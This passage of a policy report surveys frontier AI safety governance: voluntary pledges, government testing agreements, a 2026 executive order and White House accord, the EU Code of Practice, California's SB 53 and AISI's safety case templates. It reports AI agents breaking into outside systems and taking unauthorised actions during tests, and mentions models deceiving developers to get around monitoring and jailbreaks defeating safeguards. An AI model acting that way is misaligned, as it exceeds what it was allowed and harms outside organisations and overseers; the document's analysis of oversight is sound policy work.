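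The signatories also agreed that they should share more detailed information with trusted bodies, including their home governments, when they could not safely publish it. Of these pledges, this is the closest to a commitment to share safety cases. But companies had to share information only "as appropriate", and the pledge didn't set a deadline or name a specific document.

More than 11 frameworks were out when Buhl and colleagues wrote about them in early 2025. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. That is a fairly good result, given that few companies had such a policy before the summit and nobody could punish those that failed to write one. But the other eight signatories broke a simple promise that anyone could check.

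*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) assessed all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 per cent. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score low and still keep its pledge, with a document that a safety engineer in another industry would consider inadequate.

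### Testing agreements with AISI and CAISI

Governments have also asked for access to the models themselves. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that all five companies had submitted models for testing by June.

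Britain's AISI relies on similar cooperation. In 2025 the government also signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of them legally binding. They covered both research with AISI and plans to use the companies' AI in public services, so each company could expect some commercial benefit from a good relationship with the government.

Testing agreements are easier for a developer to accept because it doesn't have to write anything new, it controls what access it gives, and it gets a free expert assessment. This probably explains why so many leading developers have signed them. But access to a model doesn't reveal why its developer considers it safe enough. A government tester can find that a model helps with a certain kind of cyberattack without learning which safeguards the developer is relying on, what level of risk it accepts or how it would know if it was wrong.

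The public may learn even less. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements with NIST did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Developers may be more open with a tester that keeps its findings private. But private findings don't damage a careless company's reputation, and a voluntary system depends heavily on reputation.

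### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that turned these separate agreements into a wider programme. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump cancelled a planned signing in May because he disliked the text. PBS reported that the final order made participation voluntary and cut the period to 30 days, less than some in the industry had expected.

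The order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in stages:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
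3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defences.

The order addresses several of the developer's worries. It requires suitable protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, and safeguards against insiders who might steal information. It also bars using this programme to create a licensing requirement. In return for giving access, the developer learns how its model performs on classified tests and helps decide who uses it first.

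But the process puts the burden of proof on the government. Reviewers have at most 30 days to find out whether a model is dangerous, without a safety case to work from. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not fall under it just because it could help make a biological weapon.

Officials finished the framework in about two months. They presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The administration then decided not to publish it. Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from anonymous sources, including those in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, though one person familiar with the briefing said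 it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, they may have to limit their employees' access to the model.

That last condition would burden a company that uses its newest models in its own research. It would also reduce the risk that a model causes harm inside a company before its release, which many proposals don't cover. However, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that most worry the US government.

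People on opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval.

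Some secrecy is reasonable, since published cyber tests would help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. De Mooy accepts this but argues that the government could still publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the time limits and the possible outcomes. Export controls work this way. Companies can look up the performance thresholds, while the government keeps its assessment methods secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related complaint that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

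It is also doubtful that the programme is fully voluntary. While officials were writing the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before its wider launch. De Mooy suggests that developers probably decided resisting would be worse for them than complying. If so, their cooperation is poor evidence that voluntary measures work on their own, because the government had just shown that it could take a product off the market and had published no criteria for doing so.

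### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most detailed American pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Trump and six technology executives signed it on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems during tests. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

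The accord, which is one page plus a page of signatures, sets out four layers of controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them in detail. The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that checks the controls, and the third is an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work. The fourth is a committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

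The text of the September commitments included no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them. The table combines the commitments with the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
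|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team to check the controls | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

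The dates make the accord easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and which one, a check that the 2023 pledges did not allow.

Oddly, though, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor who starts in December may have no definite criteria to check against. The standards are also internal, so a company that sets easy ones will find the audit easy to pass. The accord does commit the companies to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which could reduce the problem if the standards they agree on are demanding.

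The wording for the board committee is weaker than the rest. The companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The committee could also meet on the day the standards come into force, with no completed audit to discuss.

The accord sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The omission matters because deception law is one of the few existing ways to hold an American company to a public promise.

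An industry body might eventually impose some discipline on developers. The task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). In American finance, such a body can fine or expel its members. The task force has also told developers to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

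Even a company that kept every promise in the accord would not have produced a safety case. It would have controls and an auditor's opinion on whether they work, but it would not have to say how much risk it considers acceptable or argue that the controls bring the risk below that level. Suppose a company monitors its models for attempts to break into other computers, and the monitoring catches 95 per cent of attempts in tests. An auditor could confirm that figure and report that the monitoring performs as designed. Whether it is tolerable to miss the other 5 per cent depends on how often models make such attempts and how much damage they could do, and a safety case would have to address both.

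The audit reports also go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to show them to the government or the public. This may make auditors and staff more frank, but the accord then mainly informs directors. Its effect will depend heavily on who counts as an independent auditor, which the companies so far have to work out themselves.

### How well do voluntary measures work?

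The best argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. Britain's offshore safety case regime took seven years after the Piper Alpha disaster to come fully into force, but officials wrote the framework under Executive Order 14409 in about nine weeks, and the accord's first deadlines fall three months after its signing. Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had made a House task force's earlier AI proposals obsolete.

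A company can revise a pledge much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and this flexibility is useful when nobody yet knows what a good safety case for frontier AI looks like. At the signing of the accord, Zuckerberg called it a start and said it would not be the only thing the companies ever did. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

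Supporters also expect companies to be more candid, because they have less to fear from admitting a weakness to a body that cannot fine them or block their products. There is some evidence for this in Britain, where AISI has no such powers. In July 2026 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and then published the findings. Both companies had let it test their models despite the risk of embarrassment. But access is only part of candour. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September report in the New York Times that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Any honest safety case would have included those warnings, but the public learned of them from leaked emails.

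Critics doubt that pledges can change much when companies are racing each other. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and changing the dynamics of the race will reduce the risks. In 2023 James Steyer, the head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said history showed that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". The compliance studies support a milder version of that claim. Companies did some of what they had promised, but the best did far more than the worst, and the worst faced no consequences.

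The studies also suggest that a pledge should name a document and a date. Most Seoul signatories published a safety framework after committing to do so by a set date, whereas outsiders struggled to check the broader promises of 2023. A government could likewise ask each company that signed the accord for one safety case, for a model already in use, by a fixed date. The company would send it through a secure channel to a body such as CAISI or AISI, which would reply with written comments and publicly confirm only that it had received the case. The burden on the company would be limited, its engineers would get useful criticism, and the public would know which companies had refused.

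A voluntary request would probably work with developers that are already fairly confident in their models. It would work less well when a developer discovers, while writing the safety case, that it can't justify releasing a valuable product. The developer could then miss the deadline, choose a different model or leave the finding out, and the government would have no power to stop it.

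## What do disclosure laws make developers show?

The EU's binding duties for developers of the most capable models took effect in August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. All four require developers to disclose something about severe risks, but they differ in whether developers must argue that the risk is acceptable or only describe what they did.

Suppose a developer finds that its model gives useful help with part of making a biological weapon, and adds a filter that blocks most requests for such help. In a description, the developer would cover the tests, the result and the filter, but in an argument it would also have to explain why the remaining risk is low enough, given that some users will get past the filter.

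The EU requires the argument, though mainly through a code of practice that companies choose to sign. California requires the description.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says that developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

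The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign it to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable, which nothing in that list explicitly requires. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although, according to the text, following it is not conclusive proof. Other companies have to show compliance in some other way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission.

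A signatory starts by writing a safety framework that sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must then justify how using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, which an ordinary safety framework need not do.

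The company may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, tests that understated what the model could do, and safeguards that people get around.

### What a model report must contain

Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must give "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold and explain how the company decided to go ahead.

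The model report has all four parts that Buhl and colleagues look for in a safety case. The company defines the scope by describing the versions of the model, how it expects people to use them and how it intends the model to behave. The acceptance criteria in its framework are the objective, and the justification is the argument.

The company must report every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the risk with and without its safeguards. It must also describe the limits of those safeguards and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let the AI Office check whether a model scored low because it could not do the task or for another reason, such as refusing.

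The model report is probably the closest thing to a legally backed safety case for frontier AI, but it is weaker than the offshore version in two ways. First, the company chooses its own objective. It can express a risk as a probability or as a label such as "moderate", and no official threshold defines whether "moderate" is acceptable. Second, the company does not need anyone's approval and only has to get the model report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

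The full report can arrive up to 15 business days after that deadline if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must still send without delay an interim report containing the justification, so the AI Office sees the argument before it sees most of the evidence.

The rules for updates are stricter. A company must revise its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe something has seriously undermined the justification, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for example when it is about to release a better model.

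### When outsiders must test the model

The Code also requires testing by independent external evaluators. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that removing this requirement had been discussed before the final version made it mandatory. A company can skip the outside test if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must then justify the omission in the model report.

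The first exemption is sensible because it spares a company from repeating the whole exercise for a smaller version of an existing model. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The exemption for a failed search is more worrying, because if there are too few qualified evaluators, a mandatory check becomes optional for the models that most need it.

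After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The evaluators can therefore contradict the company in public, but their job is to test the model, while the AI Office judges the company's argument.

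### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

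The AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the information it receives is insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can appoint experts from that panel and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

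The AI Office used the first of those powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). They went to more than 30 companies (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*) and covered copyright as well as safety and security.

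The requests followed two incidents that summer: the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office questioned both companies because it considered the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to a Euronews article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

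On 11 September the Commission's spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

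The Commission's questions are good, and they resemble the issue notes that Britain's offshore regulator used to send. But a request for information does not establish that a company broke the law, and the Commission was still gathering answers in late November. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the AI Office has ever rejected a company's justification.

It may also run into legal limits. Euronews reported that experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, but the model report is due when a company puts a model on the market. The Code's risk assessment covers a model's whole life, including development, though a company could argue that the Code is voluntary.

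An open letter to EU leaders from the Future Society and two other nonprofits warns that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its model scored on tests.

### California's Senate Bill 53

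The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with catastrophic risks, which are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

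A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from using models inside the company
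- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and cybersecurity. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, this prescribes very little, since developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A company could comply by accurately describing a weak approach.

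In the transparency report, the developer summarises its assessments and their results, which it can do in an ordinary system card, but it doesn't have to explain why those results justify releasing the model. California does require the developer to publish a justification when it makes a material change to its framework, such as lowering a threshold, but the developer doesn't have to justify the threshold it originally set.

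The law could still lead to safety cases, because it imposes a civil penalty on large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to write a safety case for every major model, the state's attorney general could sue it for breaking the promise. Such commitments are voluntary, so the law would require much less of a company that promised little.

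California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers normally send summaries on internal use every three months.

The law protects some whistleblowers more than others. Staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents may report a serious danger to the authorities even if the company has broken no law, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reports. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the law's protection. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but an engineer on a product team who noticed something dangerous but legal would have less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

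The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue. The maximum fine for the same company under the AI Act would be 3 per cent, or $300 million.

### Trust without much verification

The thinking behind the law comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a guide to putting that approach into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims.

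On this view, the main purpose of a disclosure law is to give legislators evidence to learn from before they write detailed rules. They may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that leaving out technical requirements and pre-release approvals gives companies room to experiment.

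Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism, since it does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test a model or order an audit.

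Singer and colleagues favour the law but list several problems California has to solve when implementing it, including how to decide which companies to cover. Computing power is easy to measure, but as training becomes more efficient, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. The revenue test could also miss a small company with a very capable model. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions.

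The law also leaves open how detailed a framework must be. It requires only a description of the company's approach, so officials will have to decide when a description is too vague to count. Their first decisions are likely to set the standard for every other developer, and the state would find it hard to demand more later from a company whose short framework it had already allowed.

Officials also need a way to sort incident reports by urgency and to make sure that companies report enough. California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did, without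 clearly triggering a report in California. The EU's Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

The public will learn even less. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Only a handful of companies are large enough to file many reports, so the office will find it hard to give specifics without revealing which company was involved.

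Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen the field of outside evaluators and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The internal-use summaries are the obvious tool for that preparation. They are normally due every three months, but the law lets a developer propose a different "reasonable" schedule. If models start to improve much faster, even three months could be too long.

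### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed a good deal from California's law. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two closely into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Some differences remain. The terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 included reporting incidents within 72 hours, a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The office could matter more than the larger fines, since California's reports go to an agency whose main work is responding to emergencies.

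Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that state requirements could in practice become a national standard as they converge, although the federal government may challenge some of them.

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer argue that the risk is acceptable? | Yes, against criteria it sets itself | No, it describes its approach and summarises its assessments | No, the law closely follows California's |
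| Who reads the disclosures? | The AI Office | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | The public and a new state office |
| Public or confidential? | The full model report is confidential, with a public summary where necessary | The framework and transparency report are public, with redactions, and reports to the state are confidential | The framework is public, and incident reports go to the state |
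| Outside check | Independent evaluators must test the model, with two exemptions | None required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | The state office assesses developers |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

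### Public or confidential?

The EU and California have made nearly opposite choices about who can read the most important documents. In the EU, the AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must keep it confidential. Companies publish a summary only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. In California, companies publish the main documents but may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

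Confidentiality lets a company be specific. A good argument about a biological weapons filter has to include the requests that got past it, and publishing those would help someone trying to make a weapon. The random samples in the model report can contain the same kind of material. A regulator with the full document can follow the reasoning from the test to the conclusion, which a reader of a redacted version often cannot do.

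But if a safety case is confidential and the AI Office lacks the staff or the will to challenge the company, nobody else can notice a bad argument. The public learned how poor the Piper Alpha inspections were only after the fire. Published documents attract many more readers, including rival developers and academics who know the tests well. They also let customers and investors compare companies.

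In California, a company that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but the law does not require it to send that version to the state. It is therefore possible that no one outside the company will read the redacted passages unless the attorney general investigates. The EU's rules are better on this point, because an official can at least check whether the company is hiding a weakness in its safeguards or in its argument.

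A government could combine public disclosure with confidential disclosure to a regulator. The company would publish its main claims, the level of risk it accepts, the overall test results and the names of its outside evaluators. It would give the test questions, the samples and the details of its safeguards only to the regulator. If a company announced that its filter stopped 98 per cent of dangerous requests in testing, outsiders could ask whether letting 2 per cent through was acceptable, even if they had not seen the requests. The regulator could also publish its conclusions, so that the public could judge both the company and the regulator's review.

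### Does legal exposure make companies write less?

A company that can be punished for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. If it promises to run a particular biological weapons test before every release, it breaks the law when it skips the test, but if it promises only "appropriate" tests, the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives companies a reason to say less about that risk, because each claim could turn out to be false or misleading.

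Frameworks were already vague before California could penalise anyone for breaking one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that their discretionary language limits what regulators can verify and that companies often put off specifying important details. CalMatters (2025) reported that the average transparency score a Stanford group gives AI companies had fallen over the previous year, and that only three of the 13 companies in the group's recent study regularly reported incidents. These findings date from the end of 2025, so they can't show that the law made companies more guarded. But companies were withholding information even without the threat of a lawsuit, which weakens the case for relying on voluntary disclosure instead.

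California's law reduces the incentive to say little. Its ban on misleading statements does not apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. But the law has no similar good-faith exception for failing to follow the framework, so promising little is still the safest course.

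The EU's approach makes it harder for developers to be brief. The Code lists what a model report must contain, and a signatory that leaves out an evaluation result or the limits of a safeguard has broken its commitment. The AI Office can ask for more, and a company that gives an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request can be fined. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although a plaintiff's lawyer might still be able to use the facts.

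Nobody has still settled how detailed a "detailed justification" has to be, so a company could write three cautious pages, attach hundreds of pages of test results and leave the AI Office to work out how they fit together. The AI Office could prevent this by publishing an example of an acceptable justification and sending back reports that fall short of it.

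## What research have governments paid for, and what has it produced?

A developer that has to justify a model's risks to the EU's AI Office has few worked examples to follow, and no single company has much reason to write them. Suppose a good template for one kind of safety argument costs £1 million to develop and would save each of five developers £400,000. Together they would save £2 million, but a developer that paid for the template alone would lose £600,000 while its rivals benefited for free. The five could split the bill, but they are competing to release models, and each may prefer to keep its researchers on its own products.

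A government also needs knowledge that doesn't come from the companies it judges. If only developers know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, a regulator has to take their word on which tests are good enough. Officials who have built such tests can disagree with a company and explain why.

### AISI's safety case programme

When AISI announced its safety case research in August 2024, it said that existing models lacked the capabilities to pose the most severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Capability tests were therefore enough for those models. AISI wanted to learn what a developer would have to show once such tests were no longer enough.

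AISI's researchers write safety case sketches and templates. Buhl and colleagues define a sketch as a best guess at the argument for a particular system, and a template as a rough argument that a developer can fill in for its own system. A sketch is easier to criticise because it is specific. If it describes a red team attacking a monitoring system, a reader can ask whether the team had enough attempts. But the details are partly guesses, so they may not fit the next model. A template covers more systems but leaves more of the work to the developer. AISI wanted a combination of the two.

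AISI planned to write sketches of safety cases, bring companies and outside researchers together to discuss them, and look for weaknesses. It began collaborations with two unnamed frontier developers and with research groups including Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The 2024 sketches were meant to show which evidence was missing and where experts disagreed, and AISI did not expect them to be convincing. Some experts questioned whether to start at all, since AI progress might level off before models became dangerous. AISI chose to prepare for both possibilities, and models have improved a great deal since.

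The programme's first template, on cyberattacks, came out in November 2024. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse, written with Redwood Research, the research training programme MATS and MIT. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that a red team first estimates how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how far the extra effort would deter real attackers, which gives an overall level of risk. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate, for example by paying people to report jailbreaks, and strengthens the safeguards if the risk becomes too high. AISI and its partners have also published work on control arguments.

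The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its blog posts up to late October 2026, has only three labelled "Safety Cases", the last from February 2025. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, still describes safety cases as a method that several teams use to decide which experiments to run. One team sketches the argument that a set of restrictions is sufficient, looks for abilities that would defeat the restrictions, and builds tests for them. But most of AISI's recent posts are about its tests of models and the tools it uses for them, and few are about how to argue that a model is safe.

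### The cyberattack template, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. GovAI and AISI produced the template together. Its main claim is not quantified, because the researchers thought nobody could reliably connect test results to a probability of harm. Someone else has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable, taking the model's benefits into account.

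To get from the main claim to risk models, the developer divides cyberattacks into familiar and new kinds. It can list and test the familiar ones, but it can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of. Instead, it promises to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This assumes that the developer will notice an attack in time and be willing to withdraw a profitable product, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that either assumption could fail. If the developer has released the model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.

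Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template because it supports the claim about new attacks with a list of evidence but no argument connecting the two. A reader learns that the developer has a monitoring plan but not why the plan makes the risk acceptable.

For familiar attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. That assumption is reasonable for people but riskier for AI models, which sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at harder ones. The developer may also need help from national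 cybersecurity officials to understand how attackers work, because governments keep some methods secret.

The developer can't let a model attack a real power station, so as a proxy it uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player searches a practice system for a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another whether it can exploit them. The developer sets a threshold for each set by estimating how well a more skilled attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice", would do with only internet search for help.

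Suppose apprentices solve 12 out of 40 challenges on average, and non-experts solve 4. If non-experts who use the model solve 7, the developer can claim that the model does not raise them to the level of an apprentice. The claim assumes that the challenges predict success against real infrastructure and that the threshold is set correctly. Experiments with volunteers can help to set the threshold, but volunteers have different motives and constraints from real attackers. A company that is eager to release its model may also choose challenges that the model happens to fail.

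Another problem with this example is that the developer can still report that the model stayed below the threshold, even though it nearly doubled the non-experts' score. Goemans and colleagues recognise that the template measures gains in skill and does not account for AI making attacks larger or more frequent, and they list this as a question for further research.

**From proxy tasks to evaluation results.** The developer can run the challenges automatically, let a person guide the model, or study how people perform with its help. The developer may need more than one of these methods, because an attacker who builds an automated agent around the model may accomplish more than an attacker who only chats with it.

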